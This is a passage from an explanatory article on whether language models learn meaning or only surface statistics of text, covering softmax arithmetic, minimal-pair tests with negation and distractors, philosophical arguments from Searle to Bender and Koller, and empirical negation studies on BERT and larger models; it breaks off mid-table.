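# Do Language Models Learn Meaning or Only Statistical Features of Text? Evidence from Negation, Irrelevant Content and Small Edits

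## What the question asks and how the tests work

A language model is a computer program that takes some words and calculates how likely each possible next word is. By doing this repeatedly, it can write sentences, answer questions and hold conversations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which developers train on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web.

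People disagree about whether this training teaches a model what the text means. Some think a model can't predict text well without learning much of what the text is about. Others think it learns only the observable form of the text, that is, which words appear together and in what order. Meaning is what the text says about the world, or what people use it to convey. On the second view, a model can produce convincing text without learning what it means.

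Researchers gather some of the evidence by taking a sentence and a question about it, changing the sentence slightly, and comparing the model's answers before and after. Adding the word "not" usually changes the right answer, while adding a remark about something else should leave it the same. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer and of what counts as "knowing the meaning".

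### How a model arrives at an answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other words. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

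In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model does the same task, predicting each next token in a huge body of text. After each error, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual token more probable. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. Jurafsky and Martin think the task still teaches a lot, because some words are hard to predict without knowledge. One of their examples is "The square root of 4 is", where the next token is "2". A model could get this right because training has produced something like arithmetic in it, or because that sentence was common in the training text. The prediction is the same either way, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

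Suppose a tester gives a model the following text: "The Mill Street bakery is open on Monday. Is the Mill Street bakery open on Monday? Answer:". The last step of the model's calculation gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total for all tokens:

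$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers and a three-token vocabulary, first for the original sentence and then for the same sentence with "not" before "open".

| Next token | Logit, original | $e^z$ | Probability | Logit, with "not" | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
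| Yes | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.844 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.574 |
| No | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.114 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.348 |
| It | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.042 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.078 |

The odds of "Yes" against "No" depend only on the gap between their logits. In the original the gap is 2, so "Yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "No". Adding "not" reduces the gap to 0.5 and the ratio to about 1.6. This is a large change in the right direction, but "Yes" is still more probable, so the answer is still wrong. A researcher who records only answers will therefore miss the effect of negation, which is visible in the probabilities.

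The answer also depends on how the program picks the token. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, this model will answer "No" to the original sentence about one time in nine, even with no edit to the text. Testers can avoid this by always taking the most probable token, as the paper *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does with reworded maths problems.

### Masked, autoregressive and reasoning models

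The model described so far is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the tokens before it, as almost all current chat models do. Many of the earlier tests used masked models, the best known of which is BERT. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a masked model is trained to fill in a word hidden in the middle of a text, using the words on both sides. In "The bakery is ___ on Monday, so Ana will buy her bread elsewhere", a masked model can use "elsewhere" to fill the gap with "closed", while an autoregressive model has only "The bakery is" to go on.

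The two kinds of model also need different tests. Jurafsky and Martin note that masked models aren't used to generate text, so researchers either give them a blank to fill or train them further to classify texts. With an autoregressive model, researchers can ask a question directly or compare the probabilities it assigns to two candidate answers.

Reasoning models are autoregressive models with extra training. Developers give the model problems that have a clearly right answer, such as problems in mathematics, and reward it for answering correctly. The resulting models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the text from which they predict the answer. On the bakery question, a reasoning model might first write that the shop is not open on Monday, which repeats the negation just before the final "No". A failure in a model that answers at once may well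 disappear when the same model works through steps first, so test reports need to include whether the model wrote out steps before answering.

Reasoning models also complicate the original question. They still produce one token at a time, but their training includes rewards for correct answers as well as predicting text.

### Four things that "knowing the meaning" can mean

Keller and Eisenmann point out that understanding has no agreed definition. Arguments about whether models know what text means often shift between several abilities.

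The most basic part of knowing meaning is knowing what words refer to. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, draws on the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell to explain this. "The evening star is a planet" is true and "The North Star is a planet" is false because the two names stand for different objects. Schüle argues that a model trained purely on text has no direct connection to such objects because it has no perception, so nothing ties the words "this chair" to a chair. The debate about form and meaning is mainly about whether text can make up for that.

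Knowing what would make a sentence true is a separate matter. Someone who has never been near Mill Street can know this about the bakery sentence without knowing whether the sentence is true. A sentence can have clear conditions for being true even when one of its phrases refers to nothing. Russell's example was "The present King of France is bald". He argued that this is true only if there is exactly one present King of France and he is bald. Since there is no such king, Russell concluded that the sentence is false.

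Understanding a sentence also involves drawing the right inferences from it. If every shop on Mill Street is closed on Monday, then the bakery on Mill Street is closed on Monday. Anyone who accepts the first statement and rejects the second has probably misunderstood "every" or "closed".

Finally, understanding can mean grasping what a speaker intends. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank. The reply is that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker means more than these words say, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Knowing the words of English isn't enough to work this out.

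### What a model's answers can show

All the tests discussed here are behavioural, meaning they examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Schüle contrasts this approach with studying the model's inner workings. The choice of approach affects what counts as understanding. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework in which a machine has understanding on an ability-based account if it behaves suitably and does well on tests. The same machine can lack understanding on a model-based account because it has no adequate internal representation of the subject. Behavioural tests therefore give direct evidence only about understanding in the ability-based sense.

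Of the four abilities, inference is the easiest to test this way. The tester supplies the premises, asks for the conclusion and checks it. Knowledge of when a sentence is true can be tested in part by describing a situation and asking whether the sentence is true in it. But the description is also text, so the test shows whether the model can match one piece of text with another, not whether it could match either with an actual shop. A tester can check whether the model interprets a speaker's intention as most people would, but not whether anything in the model amounts to attributing an intention to someone. Reference is the hardest to test, because questions about Venus in a text conversation test knowledge of what people have written about Venus. Some current models also process images, which allows more direct tests, but tests with "not" and added sentences nearly always use only text.

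A system can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers usually suspect a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in familiar data without being what makes it right. Word overlap is one example: a system that answers "Yes" whenever the passage and the question share most of their words will get the original bakery sentence right. A wrong answer can have more than one explanation too, since a system may fail on one occasion at something it is able to do (the distinction between competence and performance).

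### The three tests

Researchers use minimal pairs to catch shortcuts. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. All the versions below come from one sentence, and the question is always "Is the Mill Street bakery open on Monday?"

| Version | Passage | Right answer | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The Mill Street bakery is open on Monday. | Yes | |
| Negation | The Mill Street bakery is not open on Monday. | No | The model still answers "Yes" |
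| Small edit | The Mill Street bakery is closed on Monday. | No | The model still answers "Yes" |
| Distractor | The Mill Street bakery is open on Monday. The Hill Street bakery is closed on Monday. | Yes | The model now answers "No" |

Tests that use negation and small edits check for undersensitivity, which *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) defines as a model keeping the same prediction when the text's meaning has changed and the prediction should have changed with it. A distractor is added text that is meant to leave the right answer unchanged, so the error in those tests is oversensitivity, where the model changes its answer without any reason in the meaning to do so.

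Small edits work as a test because they can change a passage's meaning while keeping most of its words. The "closed" passage shares seven of its eight words with the original but has the opposite answer, whereas "You can buy bread at the Mill Street baker's on Mondays" shares far fewer and has the same answer. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a paper on how models represent sentences internally, uses pairs such as a request to describe the hunting behaviour of domestic cats and the same request with "sleeping" in place of "hunting". Counting shared words doesn't show whether two such requests mean the same thing.

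A model that ignores "not" gets every original question right and every negated version wrong, so it scores 50%, which might look like partial ability. If testers give credit only when both answers in a pair are right, the same model scores zero. Negation and distractor tests are both needed to show whether a model's answers follow the meaning, because a model that never changed its answer would do perfectly on distractors, and one that switched between "Yes" and "No" at every alteration would do perfectly on negation.

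Researchers also differ in how strictly they define an error. *Fragile Reasoning* makes changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing the names in a maths problem or writing "5 dollars" for "$5". It counts an error, which it calls a flip, only if the model solved the original problem and then got the altered one wrong. This excludes problems that were already too hard for the model. Welbl and colleagues use a stricter rule for undersensitivity. The model must keep its old answer after the change and also give it a higher probability than before. The model in the worked example would not meet this rule, because it kept its answer of "Yes" when "not" was added but the probability of that answer fell from 0.844 to 0.574.

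Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attribute distractor errors to "overstability", which sounds like the opposite of oversensitivity, but both terms can describe the same error. A model that answers "No" because of the Hill Street sentence is overstable because it fails to distinguish Hill Street from Mill Street. It is also oversensitive, in the usual sense of the word, because its final answer changes when it should stay the same. This overlap suggests that a single weakness, poor discrimination between similar sentences, could produce errors in all three tests.

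These tests work only if the tester's answer key is correct. Jia and Liang require that a person would still judge the intended answer correct after the change. They add their distractors at the end of a passage partly because a sentence in the middle can break the links between pronouns and what they refer to. If the original passage continued "It also sells coffee", inserting a sentence about the bakery on Hill Street just before that would change which bakery sells coffee. An edit meant to change the meaning can also fail to do so. Welbl and colleagues describe an automatic edit that replaced "annual" with "every year", which leaves the question's meaning the same. Even adding "not" may not change the answer, since a bakery that is "not only open on Monday but open all week" is still open on Monday.

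### Why readers expect relevance

Distractors raise a further difficulty because people normally assume that what they are told is relevant. Grice held that conversation is cooperative and that speakers are expected to follow maxims: to say what they believe to be true, give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, be clear, and be relevant. He compared this to baking, where someone mixing ingredients for a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book. He also noted that surplus information may mislead hearers because they assume there is some point to it.

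When a remark seems not to fit, hearers usually assume that there is an appropriate meaning to infer, as Davies (2000) puts it in an account of Grice's theory. With a different distractor, the passage might read, "The Mill Street bakery is open on Monday. Its oven broke on Sunday night." Strictly, the answer to the question is still "Yes", since the passage states it outright and a bakery can open without an oven. But a sensible reader might wonder why the writer mentioned the oven, and conclude that it was a warning not to count on Monday. If a model answers "No", it could have failed to keep to what the passage states, or it could have made the sort of inference that people make all the time and that grasping a speaker's intention requires.

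The Hill Street sentence is much safer, because it is plainly about another shop. Testers can also reduce the problem by giving the same items to people and seeing whether their answers change. They can warn the reader that some of the information may not matter, since on Grice's account the expectation holds only when there are no signs to the contrary. Or they can block the unwanted inference in the passage itself, for example by writing "Its oven broke on Sunday night, but this won't affect its opening hours." The *Paul Grice* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that speakers can cancel this sort of implication by adding that they don't mean it.

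Undersensitivity is harder to excuse in this way, because ordinary expectations about conversation wouldn't lead a reader to take "not open" to mean "open". The main exception is text that readers already know well. Someone who sees a famous riddle with one word changed may assume the change is a misprint and answer the riddle they remember.

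## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language models, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense (reported in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The disagreement is partly about what meaning is and partly about how much of it a learner could work out from text.

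### The argument that text isn't enough

The argument comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a set of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce fluent answers. Nobody in the room understands Chinese, so Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding them.

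The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn what symbols mean in the first place. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up a word, but its definition is in Chinese, and so are the definitions of the words in it. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and argued that symbols must at some point connect to something other than symbols.

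Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this reasoning to language models. Searle had assumed a system that already handles the symbols perfectly, while Bender and Koller asked whether training on text could ever produce one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns only by predicting text, so its training data consists entirely of form.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a person can use *e* to communicate. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same from one use to the next, but this too needs a link to something outside language, such as a way of checking a sentence against a model of the world.
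3. Data that shows only the expressions doesn't contain enough information to learn what they are paired with.
4. A system trained only on form therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it's very good at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well, because A only needs coherent replies. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can convincingly reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus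 can't give a useful answer.

The story makes two claims. The first, that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, seems right. The second is that its ignorance would eventually show in its messages, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise endless replies. This prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, for help with the bear, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but a current chatbot will give sensible advice.

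Current chatbots aren't a clean test of the argument, though, because many have learned from more than plain text. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data includes pictures, signs of whether a conversation succeeded, or labels showing that one sentence follows from another. Reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct answers, which goes beyond predicting text. Models that write and run code get feedback on whether the code worked, although van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback is mostly more text.

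### Meaning as the role a word plays

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts, rather than from the things the word refers to. People understand "justice", which isn't an object anyone can point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery, not on what they look like. People would still call something a stamp if it were made of glass or larger than a house, as long as they paid for it and attached it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

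If that's correct, text is a reasonable place to learn meaning, because people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They think that whether a model has learned meaning depends on how its internal states relate to each other, so examining its training data can't settle the question. Van Duijn and colleagues describe some evidence of this kind. In models trained only on text, the relations between colour words resembled the relations between colours in human perception.

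This reply works better for logical words like "not" than for words like "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but "not" doesn't refer to anything that can be seen. Their own example is the symbol AND, which means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. If any part of meaning can be learned from text, the meanings of logical words should be among the easiest to learn from it.

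### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning needs reference but argue that reference is easier to achieve than Bender and Koller suggest. They imagine a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet Luke has never met Peano, couldn't tell him apart from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is wrong. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, it wouldn't refer to anyone.

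On this account, Luke differs from the ants because he got the name "Peano" from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it says that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. It also explains how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

A model's training text has the same sort of history, so the model's words might refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. The model would have to count as part of the community of speakers, which may require at least a minimal intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than young children, whose words refer even though they have no clear idea of a speech community.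 *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises the worry that inheriting a causal link to human language may not be enough, and that the system's internal states may also need to have acquired the function of tracking things in the world.

Even if the externalist reply succeeds, it shows little about what a model has learned. Luke's use of the name "Peano" refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him, and a model's use of the name could too, even if the model ignored every "not" in sentences about him.

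### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything and that models don't have the right ones. Their main example is "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she can see the animal, but it is actually a cricket bat. They think most people would call her statement false, even if everyone around her assumed she was talking about cricket. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said. They extend the point to all words, because a speaker also has to follow the conventions of a particular language. For example, a "boot" can be part of a car in British English, but in Canadian English it's footwear.

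They require only that Sita's thought about the animal explain why she said "bat". She needn't be conscious of the intention or able to put it into words. They argue that models fail even this standard. A model breaks text into tokens that often aren't units of meaning, represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in both senses, and learns only which tokens tend to go together. When its output seems meaningful, readers are supplying the meaning, as they might with the ants' trail.

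The point about "bat" holds only for the start of the model's calculation. Schüle explains that transformers, the type of network behind most current models, then adjust each word's representation according to the words around it, so "play" is represented differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". There is also evidence that a model can prepare internally for what it will write later. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers found candidate rhyme words represented inside the model before it began the second line of a couplet. Suppressing the planned word or inserting another changed the second line. Planning a rhyme is very different from intending to tell someone about a bat, but this evidence makes it harder to rule out intentions just by describing how models are trained.

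Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, dispute the other half of the argument. They hold that when Claude produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning even if Claude has no intentions or other mental states. They point out that people's words can also differ from what they have in mind. Someone who says "turn left" while meaning "turn right" has still produced a sentence about turning left. This seems the more serious objection. Sita's case shows that an intention can determine which of two existing English meanings applies, but the claim that there is no meaning without an intention goes further than that.

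Researchers can test how a model handles negation without first settling whether meaning can be learned from text alone, because they can read its output as English and check whether it's correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can gain knowledge by reading outputs this way.

### What can't be recovered from statements of equality

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They began with a point about computer code that Bender and Koller had considered. Programmers often include checks such as `assert x == 3`, which tests whether *x* equals 3, and they mostly write checks they expect to pass. Someone who saw enough of these checks could learn something about what code does without running it. Ordinary text contains similar clues, such as "This cat is the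 cat that Mary owns".

The proof gives the learner far better information than any real text would. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and is correctly told whether the two have the same value in that context. It must use these answers to build a representation of each expression. The learner succeeds if another procedure, which gets the representations but no more answers, can always tell whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

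Meaning can be learned from text alone if each expression has the same value wherever it can appear, as in simple arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through a list of all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one equal to the expression. That string's position in the list becomes the representation. "2+6" and "4+4" both lead to "8", so they get the same representation, while "2+7" leads to "9" and gets a different one. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

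The method can fail when values depend on context. Suppose that each program in a language contains a visible number *n* and a function that returns True if *n* is less than *M*. The learner doesn't know *M*, which could be any whole number or infinity, and has to work out when the function has the same value as True. But it can only check a finite number of programs. If the largest *n* it checks is 1,000, it gets the same answers whether *M* is 1,001 or infinite, so it builds the same representations in both cases. Yet at *n* = 1,001, the function returns False if *M* is 1,001 and True if *M* is infinite. The same problem arises at a larger number if the learner checks more programs, so no learner can succeed for every language of this kind.

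Natural language is full of expressions whose value depends on context, such as "it" and "tall", so the proof is somewhat relevant to real models. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports a related effect in models trained on an artificial logical language. The models were substantially worse at reproducing the language's meaning when its expressions were made to depend on context and everything else was kept the same.

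But the theorem is a weak reason to think that models can't understand English. Under its definition, a single mistake in any context counts as failure, whereas people often make mistakes with language and still understand it. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages. The same difficulty also arises for learners who aren't limited to text. Someone who could run the programs for only finitely many values of *n* would be just as unable to tell whether *M* was infinite or merely very large.

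### Extracting entailment from probabilities

A later proof gave a more optimistic result for a different task, identifying entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about how people write, it is possible to work out which sentences entail which from a perfect model's probabilities.

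The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Imagine a language with three sentences about a bakery, and equal numbers of speakers with each of these beliefs:

| What the speaker believes | What the speaker might say | Chance of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| It's open every day | "It's open every day" or "It's open on Monday" | 1/2 |
| It's open on Monday but not every day | "It's open on Monday" | 1 |
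| It's closed on Monday | "It's not open on Monday" | 1 |

Each speaker makes two statements, chosen independently, so the second may repeat the first. Only speakers in the top row say "every day", so the probability of "every day" followed by "on Monday" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. The probability of saying "every day" twice is also 1/12. According to the theorem, the two probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the second, and being open every day does entail being open on Monday.

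In the other direction, the probabilities differ. "On Monday" followed by "every day" has a probability of 1/12, but "on Monday" said twice has a probability of 5/12, because speakers in the second row say it too. Those speakers believe that the bakery is open on Monday but not every day, and that possibility is why "on Monday" doesn't entail "every day". The general proof uses the same idea. Any situation where *x* is true and *y* is false adds to the probability of saying *x* twice but not to the probability of saying *x* and then *y*, so the two can be equal only if no such situation exists. Negation is even easier to detect, since "on Monday" followed by "not on Monday" has a probability of zero.

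Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also model speakers who follow a simplified version of Grice's maxims by trying to be informative while keeping their words short. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

$$\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x, \text{end})} = \frac{p(y, y)}{p(y, \text{end})}$$

The left side is the ratio of how often people say *x* and then *y* to how often they say *x* and stop. The right side is the same ratio for saying *y* and then repeating it. If *x* implies *y*, adding *y* after *x* is as pointless as repeating *y*, so the two ratios are equal.

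Applying this to a real model is difficult because the probabilities have to be accurate. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences directly would take about 10<sup>10</sup> training sentences, roughly the number used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as many. A model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula relies on the probability of someone saying the same thing twice in a row. That rarely happens, so a model can predict ordinary text well without estimating that probability accurately.

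A follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested the formula on models ranging from GPT-2 to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. The formula detected entailment well above chance on several standard datasets, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. According to the theory, people avoid stating what they have already implied, but the models treated such statements as more likely than others. The researchers then found that human writing is far more redundant than the theory allows. Depending on the source, between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them. On the standard datasets, models that were better at predicting text also did better on the reversed version of the test.

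This is good evidence that predicting text teaches models something about entailment, though the theory of why it does so needs correcting. It doesn't conflict with the 2021 proof, which is about getting perfect results from a finite number of clues. The 2022 proof assumes that the learner already knows the exact probability of every text, which no finite amount of data could guarantee. Real models have limited data and make mistakes, so neither proof shows how well they will do.

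### Why negation is a natural test

An early version of the idea that text can teach meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which Schüle traces to the linguist Zellig Harris (1954). According to this hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Negation is a hard case for simple versions of it. The table compares "birds can fly" with two other sentences, treating "cannot" as "can" and "not". Overlap is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

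| Compared with "birds can fly" | Shared words | Different words in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds can not fly | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| birds are able to fly | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

By this measure, the sentence that contradicts the original is more than twice as similar to it as the sentence that means the same thing. Counting which words appear near each other has a similar weakness. "Can" and "cannot" both come before verbs such as "fly", "swim" and "park", so they look almost interchangeable.

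A next-token predictor that treats a sentence and its negation as interchangeable will predict less accurately, because the two lead to different continuations. Merrill, Wu and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I have two cats." The next sentence might well be "One is orange", but it's very unlikely to be "I don't have a cat". A model that ignored the negation would have trouble assigning that last sentence a low probability.

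An invented example shows how much ignoring "not" increases a model's training penalty. Suppose that many stories contain either "The bird can fly" or "The bird cannot fly", followed by "To reach the island, it". After "can", the next word is "flew" 90% of the time and "swam" 10% of the time. After "cannot", the percentages are reversed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the two versions are equally common, a model that ignores "not" can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. A model that uses "not" correctly has an average penalty of 0.33, so training strongly favours using the word.

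A model gains less from learning negation when negation is rare. If only one story in twenty says "cannot", a model that ignores the word can give "flew" a probability of 0.86 every time. Its average penalty is then 0.40, while the penalty for a model that handles "not" correctly is still 0.33. The benefit of learning the difference has fallen by more than three quarters. A model can be good at predicting text overall and still get many negated sentences wrong, which is why researchers test them separately.

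## Tests with negated sentences

### Early tests on masked models

In 2020, two papers reported that adding "not" to a sentence often made little difference to what BERT predicted. *What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) used sentences from psychologists' experiments on human readers. One set contained pairs such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", with two possible endings, "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every ordinary sentence but in none of the negated ones, so it still rated "bird" as more likely than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

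To pass this test, a model has to rate "A robin is not a tree" as more likely than "A robin is not a bird". BERT learned from what people write, and people hardly ever write either sentence. They mostly use "not" to deny something that somebody might believe. Ettinger's second set partly allowed for this by including both natural sentences, such as one saying that scuba-diving isn't very dangerous with proper equipment, and less natural ones. BERT preferred the true ending in most of the natural negated sentences but in none of the less natural ones. There were only a few of each, so this is suggestive at best.

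In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2020) added "not" to statements from LAMA, a collection of factual statements with a word missing. The top predictions often stayed the same. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In a second test, they put a misleading word, which they called a misprime, before an unchanged statement. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk".

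Both errors could have the same cause. If BERT fills a gap mainly with words associated with those around it, adding "not" will have little effect, because "birds" is still associated with "fly", but adding "talk" will have a large effect. Kassner and Schütze also fine-tuned BERT, which means they trained it further on examples of one task, in this case labeling statements as true or false. BERT learned to do this for negated statements as well as ordinary ones. So it was able to use "not", but pretraining hadn't led it to do so when filling gaps.

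Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argued that these tests had removed the context that normally gives a negation its purpose. They restored some of it with short passages like "Jessica is an architect who likes to dance. She isn't happy to ___." A model that ignored "isn't" would fill the gap with "dance" as often as it does after "is". The tested models repeated the verb less often after the negation, and Gubelmann and Handschuh drew a much more optimistic conclusion than earlier researchers. However, their test is easier to pass than Ettinger's. It shows that "not" affects the prediction, but a model can avoid "dance" without choosing a word that makes sense.

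### Larger models

By 2023, researchers were running similar tests on autoregressive models. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. One of their tests used a negated version of LAMA, the collection that Kassner and Schütze had used. It gave models sentences such as "Baseball isn't a type of" and checked their most probable next words against a list of wrong answers. The score is an error rate:

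$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{probability of the top } k \text{ words that are on the list}}{\text{total probability of the top } k \text{ words}}$$

Suppose a model's three most probable words are "sport" (0.4), "food" (0.2) and "music" (0.1), and only "sport" is on the list. The hit rate is 0.4 divided by the sum of the three probabilities, 0.7, which gives 0.57.

In the GPT-Neo family of models, the hit rate was below 0.15 at every size, so the models mostly avoided the listed words. Their true error rate may be higher, since the list can't include every wrong answer. But the larger models had higher error rates than the smaller ones. Truong and colleagues link this to larger models memorising more of their training text. A model that has learned "baseball is a type of sport" more firmly is less likely to change its answer when "not" is added.

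Adding context didn't help. When the researchers put "Baseball is a type of sport" before the negated sentence, hit rates rose sharply because the models tended to repeat the word they had just seen. This is similar to the misprime effect in BERT. Context may help a model when it gives the negation some purpose, but it can also make a wrong answer more likely if it contains that answer.

The same paper also tested whether models could tell synonyms from antonyms. The GPT-Neo models did no better than chance on pairs such as "bad" and "good", although a fine-tuned BERT had reached 92.5% on the same task. The models also had to judge inferences, which negation can reverse. If a man owns a dog, he owns an animal, but if he doesn't own a dog, he may still own a cat. Most models scored below chance on inferences involving negation. Only instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further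 to follow requests, scored above chance. Nearly all chat models today are trained this way.

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) built a much larger test of 381,300 sentences in *This is not a Dataset*. They generated the sentences by inserting words from WordNet, a database of how words are related, into templates. To make false statements, they replaced one of the words with an unrelated one. About two thirds of the sentences contain a negation. The model has to answer "True" or "False" for each sentence. The table gives an example of each main kind of sentence and two models' scores on all sentences of that kind.

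| Example | Right answer | LLaMA-65B | Flan-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 3.1% | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.3% | 6.2% |

LLaMA-65B, which had no instruction tuning, answered "True" to almost everything. Flan-T5-xxl, which was instruction-tuned, did well on the ordinary sentences, so it had learned many of the facts. But it answered "False" to nearly every negated sentence, as though "never" were a sign of falsehood. The fourth row shows that it was using this shortcut, although the second row alone would suggest that it had mastered negation.

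Two native English speakers checked 220 of the sentences and agreed with about 90% of the labels. One thought a speaker might plausibly say 20% of the sentences, and the other thought so of 46%. One of the stranger sentences is "Officers are not members of laws in any context." García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that strange sentences may be useful, because a model can't rely on having seen the words together before. They tested only models from 2023 or earlier and left out closed models such as GPT-4.

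### Why larger models did worse, then better

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation for why larger models sometimes did worse. It introduced NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions containing negation. As model size increased, accuracy fell with weaker model families and simpler prompts, fell and then rose with stronger ones, and rose throughout with the strongest.

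They proposed that a model needs two abilities to answer these questions: knowing the answer to the original question, and acting on the negation. The first improves steadily with size, while the second stays near zero for a while and then improves quickly. Suppose that there are two options, that a model picks the right answer to the original question with probability *q*, and that it acts on the negation with probability *n*. If the two are independent, it answers the negated question correctly when it does both or neither:

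$$\text{accuracy} = qn + (1-q)(1-n)$$

With invented numbers, this gives the following:

| Model | *q* | *n* | Accuracy on negated questions |
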